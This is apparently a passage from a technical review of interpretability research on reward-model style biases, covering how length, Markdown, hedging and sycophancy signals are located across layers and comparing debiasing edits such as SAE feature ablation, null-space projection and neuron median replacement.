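Most neurons that track length are in query projections, while those that track other properties are often in the up and gate projections, which form the first stage of the MLP.

Most of the length neurons are in the query projections, which is a strong concentration because those projections contain few of the model's neurons. FsfairX has 2,232,320 neurons by the researchers' count, or about 70,000 per layer. In Llama-3-8B, the query projection has 4,096 outputs per layer, about 6 percent of that total, while the up and gate projections together have 28,672, about 41 percent. A random selection of neurons would therefore include many from the up and gate projections, so finding bold-text neurons there is unremarkable.

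Attention compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens and reads most from the tokens whose keys match. The model computes the last token's query from that token's own hidden state before attention reads anything, so the length information must already have reached the token from an earlier layer. Shinoda and colleagues consider the result reasonable because, at the last token, only the query can attend to the whole context, but this doesn't explain how the length information got there before the query was computed.

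Research on language models suggests how a query might use length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence of a requested number of words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its target length. In a related test with random strings, the keys of these heads represented the target length and the queries represented the current position in the string. A query matched a key most closely when the position equalled the target. Length neurons in a reward model's queries could be left over from a similar mechanism in the base model, but nobody has tested this in GRM or FsfairX.

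### How the two searches compare

| | Sun and colleagues | Shinoda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Six based on Llama-3.1-8B | One based on Gemma-2-2B, one on Llama-3-8B |
| Unit | SAE feature from the base model | Single neuron |
| Measure | Difference within matched pairs | Rank correlation across answers |
| Tokens | Average over ordinary tokens | Last token |
| Layers searched | 0–9 of 32 | All |
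| Where most of them lie | Layers 1–3 | Early layers, except overlap in FsfairX |

An early-layer result means something different in each search. Sun and colleagues average over tokens, so their search can find asterisks at the positions where they occur, which requires no attention. It can't show whether style information has reached the last token. Shinoda and colleagues look at the last token, which is usually the same end marker in every answer, so any style information there must have come from earlier tokens. If the neurons they found do track style, some of that information reaches the last token within the early layers.

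Shinoda and colleagues also provide the better evidence about later layers, since they searched all of them. But a search for single neurons can miss information spread across many. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the second layer's attention output in Llama-2-13B to predict each token's position in the generated text. When the prompt set no length, all 5,120 numbers in that attention output together explained 96 percent of the variation in position (R² = 0.96), while the best single number explained 11 percent. If later layers spread style information across more neurons than early layers do, the strongest individual neurons would appear in early layers even if later layers contained just as much of that information.

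The question and wording are the same within a matched pair, so any difference in activation must come from the markup. Correlations across RewardBench answers are harder to interpret because the answers also differ in topic, quality and purpose. Refusals of harmful requests tend to be short, for instance, so a neuron that detects refusals would correlate with length. Longer answers also usually have more paragraphs, so some of the length neurons and paragraph neurons could be tracking the same thing.

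The result for bold text may rest on few examples. On RewardBench pairs where the preferred answer has less bold text, Shinoda and colleagues report only accuracies of 66.67 or 100 percent, which would fit a group of only three pairs. On pairs where the preferred answer has more bold text, every accuracy is a multiple of 2 percent, which would fit a group of 50. If bold text is equally rare in the sample used to find the neurons, most answers there contain no double asterisks, and the correlations depend on the few that do.

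### Missing controls

Neither paper maps an unrelated property for comparison. Taking the 500 most correlated neurons always produces 500 neurons, even for a property that the network doesn't represent. With 500 answers and 2.2 million independent neurons, the top 500 would have correlations above about 0.16 by chance alone, though the exact figure would differ for real neurons, which aren't independent. Shuffling the style measurements among the answers and repeating the search would be a useful control. If the shuffled version also selected mainly early neurons, the concentration in early layers would reflect how activations vary across layers in general.

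All five properties in the correlational search are surface features, so a second control would use a real property that isn't stylistic, such as whether the answer is correct or whether it is about medicine. If neurons that track correctness were in later layers, that would support the claim that reward models process style early and substance late. If they were also in early layers, we would learn little from the map about style in particular.

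Sun and colleagues could make a similar comparison with little extra work. They already ran the same search on pairs that differ in politeness, which depends more on words than on special characters. Counting those features by layer would show whether the concentration in layers 1 to 3 is specific to markup. They could also run the search on pairs with identical formatting but different factual content.

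### How language models represent length

Sun and colleagues connect their result to two 2019 studies of BERT, an early language model, which described a progression from surface and grammatical information in lower layers to meaning in higher ones. BERT was a different kind of network that read text in both directions and did not score answers, so these studies make the result plausible but are not evidence about current reward models. More recent research on length is more relevant because it uses the same kind of network and, in some cases, the same model families.

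Length information appears early. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted that number with an R² of 0.985. Removing the directions that represent the count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, so the model uses this information.

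Searches based on correlation can miss this form of representation. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in the first layers that each respond to a range of counts. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Together, the ten features trace a curve through a space of about six dimensions. Spearman's ρ detects neurons whose activation keeps rising or falling with length, but it can miss one that peaks in the middle. If the activations for the four answer lengths above were 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, ρ would be only 0.2, even though the neuron distinguishes medium-length answers from the others. Shinoda and colleagues could have missed such neurons in any layer.

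Tracking the length of existing text and planning how much to write seem to involve different layers. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) fitted probes to each layer of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of its responses. Probes on the last token were accurate by layer 2 and stayed accurate in later layers. Probes on the first token, when the response didn't yet exist, recovered almost nothing before about layer 10. The last-token result is more relevant to reward models because they receive finished answers, and it is consistent with the length neurons found in early layers of GRM and FsfairX.

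Dunefsky and colleagues could change where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, ended a sentence by patching its representation of the requested sentence length between about layer 4 and layer 18. Patching it after layer 18 had almost no effect, because the attention heads in that layer had already read the information.

Length can also be predicted from much later layers. Moon and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families on a summarisation task and usually got their best predictions of position from the attention output of the second layer. In Llama-3-8B, the R² for that output was 0.98 with no length instruction. For the full residual stream, it was 0.95 after the second layer and 0.88 after the last. These are language models, and reward training could change the last layer considerably. But if a reward model based on Llama-3-8B keeps most of this information,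 its head has access to the answer's length in the final hidden state.

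## What can be read from the final layer

An answer's length can affect the score only if the final hidden state changes with length along the reward direction w. When the head is linear, researchers can directly calculate this change and how much each layer adds to the score.

### Splitting the score by layer

Nadaf multiplies each term of the residual-stream sum by w, which splits the score into one part per block:

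r = w · starting vector + Σ (w · attention output + w · MLP output) + b

The sum runs over all layers. Each product is one block's attribution, and a 32-layer model has 65 attributions, counting the one for the starting vector. For a preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's attributions from the preferred answer's gives each block's share of the score gap, and b cancels.

Suppose a two-layer model scores the preferred answer 2.0 higher than the rejected one. The starting vector contributes nothing to this gap if both answers end with the same token. The first layer's attention might contribute 0.1 and its MLP −0.1, while the second layer's attention contributes 0.5 and its MLP 1.5. The last MLP then accounts for three quarters of the gap.

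Attribution counts only what a block adds along w. A block that detects bold text and writes the result perpendicular to w has an attribution of zero, even if a later block reads that result and raises the score. Activation patching also measures these indirect effects, and it ranks the blocks very differently.

The split is also approximate because Nadaf's attributions leave out a normalization step. Llama models divide the final hidden state by its root mean square just before the head, and the divisor differs between answers. Nadaf reports that omitting this step makes little difference to the depth measurements below.

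### The preference gap appears late

The same multiplication can be done after any layer. Nadaf's Reward Lens multiplies the residual stream after each layer by w, computes the gap between the two answers' scores, and records the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final size. In the example above, the gap is 0 after the first layer and 2.0 after the second, so it passes the halfway point in the second layer.

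Nadaf ran this on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, with 200 RewardBench pairs for each of three dimensions and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the mean depth as a fraction of the network, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
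| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

A depth of 0.90 is around the 29th of 32 layers. Skywork may represent the same preference earlier in a different direction, because training fits w to the final layer. For language models, the "tuned lens" addresses this problem by fitting a separate translation for each layer, but the Reward Lens uses w throughout. The result therefore shows when the preference lines up with w, which could be well after the model has computed which answer is better.

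The ArmoRM figures are harder to interpret. Nadaf sees the lower and more variable depths as a sign of the model's multi-objective design, but some of the variation could come from measuring along ArmoRM's averaged direction, which the model never uses for scoring.

Nadaf also compared the two models' curves on one pair from each of three dimensions and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. This is weak evidence of a shared process, since any two gaps that start near zero and grow with depth will correlate.

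Attribution results are similar. In Skywork, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for 198 or 199 of every 200 pairs, and the one before it for 195 to 197. In one helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units. ArmoRM's last MLP was in the top ten for 192 to 196 of every 200 pairs, but its other top contributors varied more. For safety, the MLP in layer 12 ranked second.

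Skywork doesn't seem to have separate late blocks for verbosity. Its top-ten lists for the four dimensions share at least nine of their ten blocks, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM. However, the last MLPs might top every list because their outputs are large. Repeating the ranking with a random direction in place of w would test this. If the same MLPs still ranked highest, their rank would be only weak evidence of a specific role in reward.

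### A verbosity direction in two reward models

Nadaf took pairs of examples that differ in one property, such as verbosity, and averaged the differences between their final hidden states. The concept direction v is this average scaled to length one. Its alignment with the reward direction w is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

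The verbosity direction has an alignment of 0.323 in Skywork and −0.052 in ArmoRM. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so Skywork's figure is very unlikely to be due to chance. Moving a hidden state along the verbosity direction raises Skywork's score and slightly lowers ArmoRM's, at least when measured along ArmoRM's averaged direction.

This alignment is weaker evidence about encoding than it seems. Apart from the rescaling step, w multiplied by the average difference in hidden states is the average difference in scores, so the alignment is positive whenever the verbose examples score higher on average, for whatever reason. It is in effect a scoring test, and it has the same weakness if the examples differ in more than verbosity.

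Nadaf's other results suggest that the positive examples may share something else that Skywork rewards, such as being more complete. In Skywork, confidence has an alignment of 0.261 and hedging 0.245, although we would expect opposite properties to have opposite signs. In a separate test on three pairs with the same content at different lengths, Skywork scored the longer versions lower. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to treat 0.323 as a measure of length bias.

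Nadaf also added multiples of each concept direction to the hidden state and measured the change in score. Skywork's score rose linearly, by 0.911 per unit of verbosity. The head's arithmetic largely guarantees this at the final layer, because adding αv changes the score by about α(w · v). Dividing each of Skywork's six slopes by its alignment gives nearly the same number, between 2.8 and 2.95, so the slopes are the alignments in different units.

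### Removing a direction from the final hidden state

Fein and colleagues build directions in almost the same way, but use them to correct the score. They take the final-layer hidden state at the last token for two groups of examples and compute

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / ‖mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻‖

This is a difference-of-means probe. For length, h⁺ comes from verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems and h⁻ from concise correct solutions to the same problems. For hedging, the two groups contain the same answers with and without the hedging phrase. Null-space projection then subtracts the component along p:

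h_null = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the component disappears completely. To remove several directions at once, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular to each other.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first tracking correctness and the second length. Let w be (1, −0.5), so that the model penalises length, and let b be 0. The verbose and concise correct answers differ only in the second number, so p is (0, 1).

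| Answer | h | Score | h after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 1.5 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Verbose, correct | (2, 4) | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Concise, incorrect | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Before the projection, the incorrect answer beats the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct answers win.

Real differences are unlikely to be this clean. If making the answer verbose moved its hidden state from (2, 1) to (5, 5), p would be (0.6, 0.8). Removing p would still give the two correct answers equal scores, but it would also remove some of the correctness signal, shrinking the gap between the concise correct and incorrect answers from 1 to 0.88.

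With a linear head, the new score (for α = 1) can also be written as

r_null = (w − (w · p)p) · h + b

So the method is equivalent to editing the head to make the reward direction perpendicular to p, while leaving the layers unchanged. The two groups used to fit the probe are then guaranteed to get the same average score, whether the model originally rewarded or penalised the property. Because of this guarantee, only results on other data are informative.

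### Effects on length and hedging

The table shows the effect of removing the length direction. The first two columns give accuracy when the correct GSM8K solution is concise or verbose, and the third gives the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct (%) | Verbose correct (%) | Correlation, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
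| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.465 → 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.267 → 0.305 |

With the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B improves most, from 56.2 to 75.5 percent on verbose correct solutions, and hardly changes on concise ones. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically significant. In DeBERTa, the correction removes nearly all of the correlation with length on RewardBench 2, even though the probe was derived only from maths solutions, but it also removes the model's apparent skill on verbose solutions.

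AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation with length on RewardBench 2 rises from 0.369 to 0.441 instead of falling. Fein and colleagues expected this increase, because removing the model's penalty on verbosity raises the scores of long answers, which already tend to score higher on RewardBench 2. The explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the positive correlation comes from something outside the direction the probe found. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between prompts. For a test on open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues fitted new length probes instead of reusing the GSM8K ones, and they note that the choice of examples matters.

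Removing the hedging direction works more evenly. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 9.4 to 30.6 points. Afterward, the average reduction was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The effect also carried over to RewardBench 2. In 257 cases where the correction changed which answer a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40.

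A related experiment shows that removing a direction completely can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to correct answers and checked whether each model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. Removing the confidence direction at full strength (α = 1) raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation was almost unchanged at 0.353. The two models come from the same training pipeline, yet the confidence direction seems to be mostly bias in the Qwen model and partly useful information in the Llama model.

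### The cost to general accuracy

Removing the length direction lowers mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. DeBERTa loses 2.2 points and AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 1.9, while the two 8B Skywork models barely change. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does no significant harm, using a test that allows a loss of up to 5 points. That margin is generous, because 5 points is also the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

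Accuracy can also barely change when the scores change a lot. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 units, although no Skywork model's accuracy moved by more than 0.6 points. About three quarters of that gap therefore lay along a direction meant to capture a single hedging phrase. The direction must separate good answers from bad ones more generally, and other directions must contain enough of the same information to preserve the rankings.

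The size of the gap matters in training because, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shrinking every score to a quarter would have the same effect as making that penalty four times as large. A benchmark that checks only which answer scores higher can't detect the shrinkage.

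They also argue that removing one bias can push training towards another, correlated bias. In their experiments, a length penalty shortened a model's responses as intended but made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. That penalty acted on the score, but the concern also applies to removing a hidden direction. After a length projection, w no longer responds to p, but it still responds to confidence and everything else that varies with length. In a re-evaluation that used reward models to choose among many answers, the length probe improved the results for four of the five models.

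### How many directions a bias occupies

Removing a single direction does not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and fitted a probe to the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with it. Removing the probe's direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in many cases, but usually reduced agreement with correct ones too. On BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with wrong suggestions 36.5 percent of the time before the correction and 16.0 percent after it. Its rate of accepting helpful suggestions on questions it would otherwise get wrong fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, the correction raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and lowered acceptance of helpful ones from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

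Fein and colleagues distinguish low-complexity biases such as length and hedging, which can largely be corrected with a single direction, from high-complexity ones such as sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles. To check this, they trained a linear classifier on final-layer hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The table gives the AUC before and after the removal. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

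| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Model style | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.732 → 0.537 | 0.491 → 0.534 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.659 → 0.536 | 0.606 → 0.378 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.669 → 0.621 | 0.613 → 0.489 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.723 → 0.535 | 0.771 → 0.455 |
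| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.850 → 0.534 | 0.566 → 0.511 |

Hedging fits the low-complexity description well because a single direction accounts for nearly everything a linear classifier can detect. The same is true of length in AllenAI-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, however, the second classifier for length still reaches 0.770, so length must occupy more than one direction.

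The evidence for the high-complexity group is weaker. Fein and colleagues say that no single direction captures model style, but the second classifier falls to about 0.54 in four of the five models, which is closer to chance than its result for length in most of them. Model style stands out in these figures because even the first classifier detects it poorly.

The sycophancy column compares agreement with wrong suggestions to agreement with correct ones, whereas the sycophancy probe compares agreement to disagreement. A low AUC in this column means that a linear classifier can't separate the two kinds of agreement. Agreement itself might still occupy a single direction, in which case the projection would remove both kinds together. That would explain the failure without assuming that many directions are involved.

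The number of directions also doesn't predict how well the correction works. Skywork-Llama-8B has less length information left over than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (0.587 against 0.770), but its accuracy on verbose solutions improves by only 2.1 points, compared with 8.4. The effect of the projection depends on how much weight w gives to that information, which the classifier doesn't measure because it only detects what the final layer contains.

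### Early detection and late weighting

The early-layer searches and the final-layer results are compatible. Suppose the hidden state again has two numbers and w is (1, 0), so only the first affects the score. An early block detects bold text and adds 2 to the second number. The last MLP adds half of the second number to the first, raising the score by 1. A search for formatting features would find the early block, while attribution would assign the whole increase to the last MLP.

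This account could explain why the six Llama reward models rely on style to such different degrees despite their similar early-layer maps. They could have inherited the same detectors from Llama-3.1-8B and learned to weight them differently. Sun and colleagues similarly propose that the models share formatting representations but differ in how much these contribute to the score.

The evidence for each step is uneven:

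- **Early detection.** Sun and colleagues found Markdown features in layers 1 to 3, but didn't search beyond layer 9. Their suggestion that later layers merge formatting with content is an inference.
- **Arrival at the final layer.** Fein and colleagues' classifiers recover length and hedging there in all five of their models. They didn't test Markdown.
- **Use by the head.** Removing the length or hedging direction changes the scores, so the head does use what lies along it. This doesn't show that the weighting happens late. Anything that affects the score has to pass through the final hidden state, including a bonus that an early block wrote directly along w.
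- **Late weighting.** Nadaf's attributions are the only direct evidence, and they describe the whole gap between ordinary preferred and rejected answers, not the part due to style.

Each of the three papers studies a different release of Skywork's Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters.

Running the Reward Lens on Sun and colleagues' matched Markdown and plain-text pairs would test the last step. A formatting bonus that appeared along w only in the last few layers would support late weighting. If most of the bonus were already there by layer 5, the early layers would be producing it themselves.

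## What happens when style features are removed inside the model

Sun and colleagues tested whether the Markdown features they had found in the early layers affect the score. For each of their six Llama reward models, they took the ten highest-scoring features, which were usually spread across three to five layers, and ablated them at every ordinary token while the model scored each answer. The procedure changes no weights and requires 10 to 15 percent more computation.

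On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy–Hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 41.6 → 27.4 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 40.3 → 26.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 30.2 → 17.3 |
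| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 34.5 → 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 46.9 → 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 58.0 → 42.2 |

This is roughly what a smaller style bonus would produce. Let b again be the style bonus and c the correct response's lead when the styles match. If the ablation lowers b from 2 to 1, the correct response starts to win Hard comparisons where c is between 1 and 2, and starts to lose Easy comparisons where c is between −2 and −1. Normal comparisons don't involve b. Since c is positive in about three quarters of pairs, we expect the Hard gain to exceed the Easy loss, and it does in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2.

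The ablated features seem to carry part of the style bonus. An edit that only damaged the model could also narrow the gap, because damage pushes every accuracy towards 50 percent, but it would lower Normal accuracy too and would not lift Skywork's Hard accuracy from below 50 to 56.5 percent. Tulu's Hard accuracy does move towards 50 percent, but its Normal accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

In Skywork, the ablation closes about a third of the gap. Some of the remaining 27.4 points probably reflect length, which the ablation doesn't target. The rest could come from formatting features outside the ten, including any in layers 10 to 31.

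The models also still differ in how much they rely on style. The ablation reduced the difference between the largest and smallest gaps only from 27.8 to 24.9 points, so most of what makes Tulu more sensitive to style than URM remains after these features are removed.

### Choosing the number of features

Sun and colleagues varied the number of ablated features in Skywork from 5 to 50. With more features ablated, Easy and Hard accuracy moved closer together, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0 and 74.9 percent. Average accuracy peaked at about 72.1 percent with 30 features, compared with 71.5 percent with the default ten. The signal therefore extends beyond the top ten features, although some of the others may duplicate it in neighbouring layers.

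Two searches can select mostly the same features and still differ widely in how much ablating them reduces style bias. The search with 100 pairs found six of the default top ten, but ablating its selection raised Hard accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the default. Average accuracy was similar (70.6 percent against 71.5 for the default), and Sun and colleagues describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable, but most of the debiasing effect was lost. Much of that effect must depend on the four features the smaller search missed, alone or in combination with the others.

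Removing the features found by the 50-pair search raised Hard accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered Easy by 8.1 and Normal by 4.6. The Easy–Hard gap shrank from 41.6 to 32.7 points, mostly because Easy accuracy fell. A smaller gap is therefore evidence of debiasing only if Normal accuracy does not fall.

Features selected with pairs from RM-Bench gave the best result, raising Hard accuracy to 60.5 percent and reducing the gap to 21.5 points. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on synthetic data. However, they selected and tested the features on the same benchmark, so the result may overstate how well those features would work on other data.

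### The politeness test

The same procedure appears to work for politeness in Skywork. Sun and colleagues took 200 maths and code comparisons from RM-Bench in which both responses were plain text, and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses. They then ablated politeness features, which they had found with a separate set of matched pairs. This raised Skywork's accuracy from 61.0 to 66.0 percent, slightly above the 65.5 percent without the added phrases.

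On 200 comparisons, these figures correspond to 131, 122 and 132 correct choices, a net change of nine or ten. Sun and colleagues don't report how many choices changed in each direction, so it is unclear whether this could be chance. They also don't report the ablated model's accuracy on the original responses. If that were 70 percent, for example, the polite phrases would still be lowering accuracy by four percentage points after the ablation.

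### Does the edit need a sparse autoencoder?

Sun and colleagues call sparse feature decomposition "a prerequisite for effective debiasing". Their evidence is a comparison with a simpler edit. At each target layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain versions,

d = mean of (h for Markdown − h for plain text),

and subtracted d from the hidden states of every response. Average accuracy on RM-Bench fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent in the six models. Sun and colleagues conclude that d mixes formatting with content, so that subtracting it destroys information about both.

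This edit is a weak rival because it subtracts the same vector from both responses. In a linear model, it would have no effect on the comparison:

w · (h₁ − d) − w · (h₂ − d) = w · (h₁ − h₂)

Suppose the first number in a hidden state tracks content, the second tracks formatting, and w is (1, 0.5). A formatted answer at (2, 3) scores 3.5, and its plain version at (2, 1) scores 2.5. The difference between the two states, d, is (0, 2). Subtracting d from both gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which score 2.5 and 1.5, so the formatted answer still scores 1 point higher. Any effect on real preferences must come from nonlinear steps in later layers, which receive hidden states unlike those they normally process.

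Editing several layers makes this worse. If a formatting signal of size 1 enters in layer 1 and stays in the residual stream, the measured difference is 1 in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting it in all three layers removes 3 units, from plain answers as well as formatted ones. The SAE ablation doesn't have this problem, because it removes nothing when the feature is inactive on a plain answer.

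The subtraction reversed Skywork's style preference, which doesn't look like the removal of a signal either. Easy accuracy fell to 20.8 percent and Hard accuracy rose to 81.5, whereas erasing formatting would have moved the two towards each other. The model still distinguished the styles, but with Normal accuracy at 54.0 percent, it had lost most of its ability to recognise the correct answer. URM, which its developers fine-tuned from Skywork, shows almost the same reversal (20.3 percent on Easy and 80.9 on Hard). The other four models mostly fell to near chance, without a large reversal.

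Null-space projection is a fairer comparison because it removes each response's own component along a direction. In the example above, it would move both answers to (2, 0) and give them the same score. Fein and colleagues used it with the same kind of vector as d to reduce length and hedging biases, with little loss of general accuracy. Debiasing therefore doesn't always require sparse decomposition. Sparse decomposition might still work better for Markdown, since Fein and colleagues edited only the final layer and worked on other biases. To find out, researchers would need to run both methods on the same models, pairs and layers.

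### Reconstruction alone, and stripping the Markdown

The ablation also introduces the SAE's reconstruction errors, which change the score by about a point even when no features are removed. Sun and colleagues don't report how reconstruction alone affects RM-Bench accuracy. The sweep over the number of features starts at five, and a run with zero would provide this control. If reconstruction alone raised Hard accuracy by several points, less of the improvement would come from removing the ten features. Ablating ten random, similarly active features from the same layers would be another useful control.

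A more practical comparison is with deleting the Markdown before the reward model sees the answer. This needs no access to the model's layers, and matched Markdown and plain versions get identical scores by construction. Sun and colleagues don't test it, and it seems to be missing from the wider literature too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares nine ways to reduce bias in language models that judge answers. Four of the five models it tests clearly favoured Markdown over plain prose with the same content, but all nine strategies change the judge's prompt or combine several verdicts, and none removes the formatting.

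The data needed for a first estimate already exist. Scoring a model on RM-Bench gives a separate accuracy for each of the nine pairings of styles that Liu and colleagues defined. Let A be the accuracy when the correct response is concise and the incorrect one is detailed plain text, and B the accuracy when both are detailed plain text. Replacing every Markdown response with its plain version turns two of the three Hard comparisons into the first pairing and the third into the second, so

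Hard accuracy after stripping ≈ (2A + B) / 3

The estimate would be least reliable for safety prompts, where the plain versions are much shorter than the Markdown ones. It would also leave most of the length effect in place, because A compares a short answer with a long one.

If stripping Markdown from the text worked as well as the ablation, the ablation would have little practical use against Markdown. It would still help show where the model processes formatting, and it could still be useful for features such as politeness or confidence, which are harder to delete from the text.

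### Replacing neurons with their medians

Shinoda and colleagues edited the neurons they had found to correlate with style, replacing each one's activation with its median over the 500 RewardBench examples from the search. If m stands for the chosen neurons and m* for their medians, the comparison becomes

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two answers, each with its prompt. Unlike subtracting a fixed vector, this removes the difference between the two answers at those neurons. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero and copying one answer's activations into the other, but medians worked best. They used the same 500 examples to choose how many neurons to edit for each property. The search settled on 1.7 percent of all neurons in GRM, their Gemma-based model, and 0.085 percent in FsfairX, their Llama-based one.

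The table shows RM-Bench results for this method and for two corrections that adjust the score without using the model's internals. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the length regression estimates the part of the score that depends on length and subtracts it.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 41.00 |
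| GRM | Neuron medians | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 38.59 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 32.75 |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 2.56 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 38.61 |
| FsfairX | Neuron medians | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 39.91 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 22.84 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | −20.43 |

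The median replacement has little effect. It narrows GRM's gap by 2.4 points and widens FsfairX's by 1.3. On RewardBench, accuracy rises by less than 0.1 points in both models when the preferred answer is the shorter one. It falls by 1.07 points in GRM and 0.72 in FsfairX when the preferred answer has fewer paragraph breaks.

Shinoda and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. In the pairs GRM chose, the preferred response had more exclamation marks 61.90 percent of the time, down from 67.61 percent, and was longer 51.71 percent of the time, down from 54.85 percent. For FsfairX, both percentages rose slightly.

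The paper suggests that FsfairX changed less because the search chose far fewer of its neurons. That is plausible, but other explanations fit the result equally well. The chosen neurons may track style without influencing the score, or other neurons may carry the same information. Editing the same fraction of neurons in both models would test the first explanation. Editing an equal number of random neurons would show whether the small changes are related to style.

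Easy accuracy on RM-Bench is high partly because style favours the correct answer, so a method that reduces the style bonus should lower it. Sun and colleagues expect this drop because the model loses a shortcut. Their view is more convincing here than that of Shinoda and colleagues, who present stable Easy accuracy as an advantage of their method. By Sun and colleagues' standard, the simple length penalty did better than the neuron edit in both models, narrowing the gap by 8.3 points in GRM and 15.8 in FsfairX without lowering Normal accuracy. This suggests that length accounts for much of the gap, though the penalty could partly be offsetting a preference for Markdown, since RM-Bench's Markdown answers are also its longest.

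### Patching whole blocks

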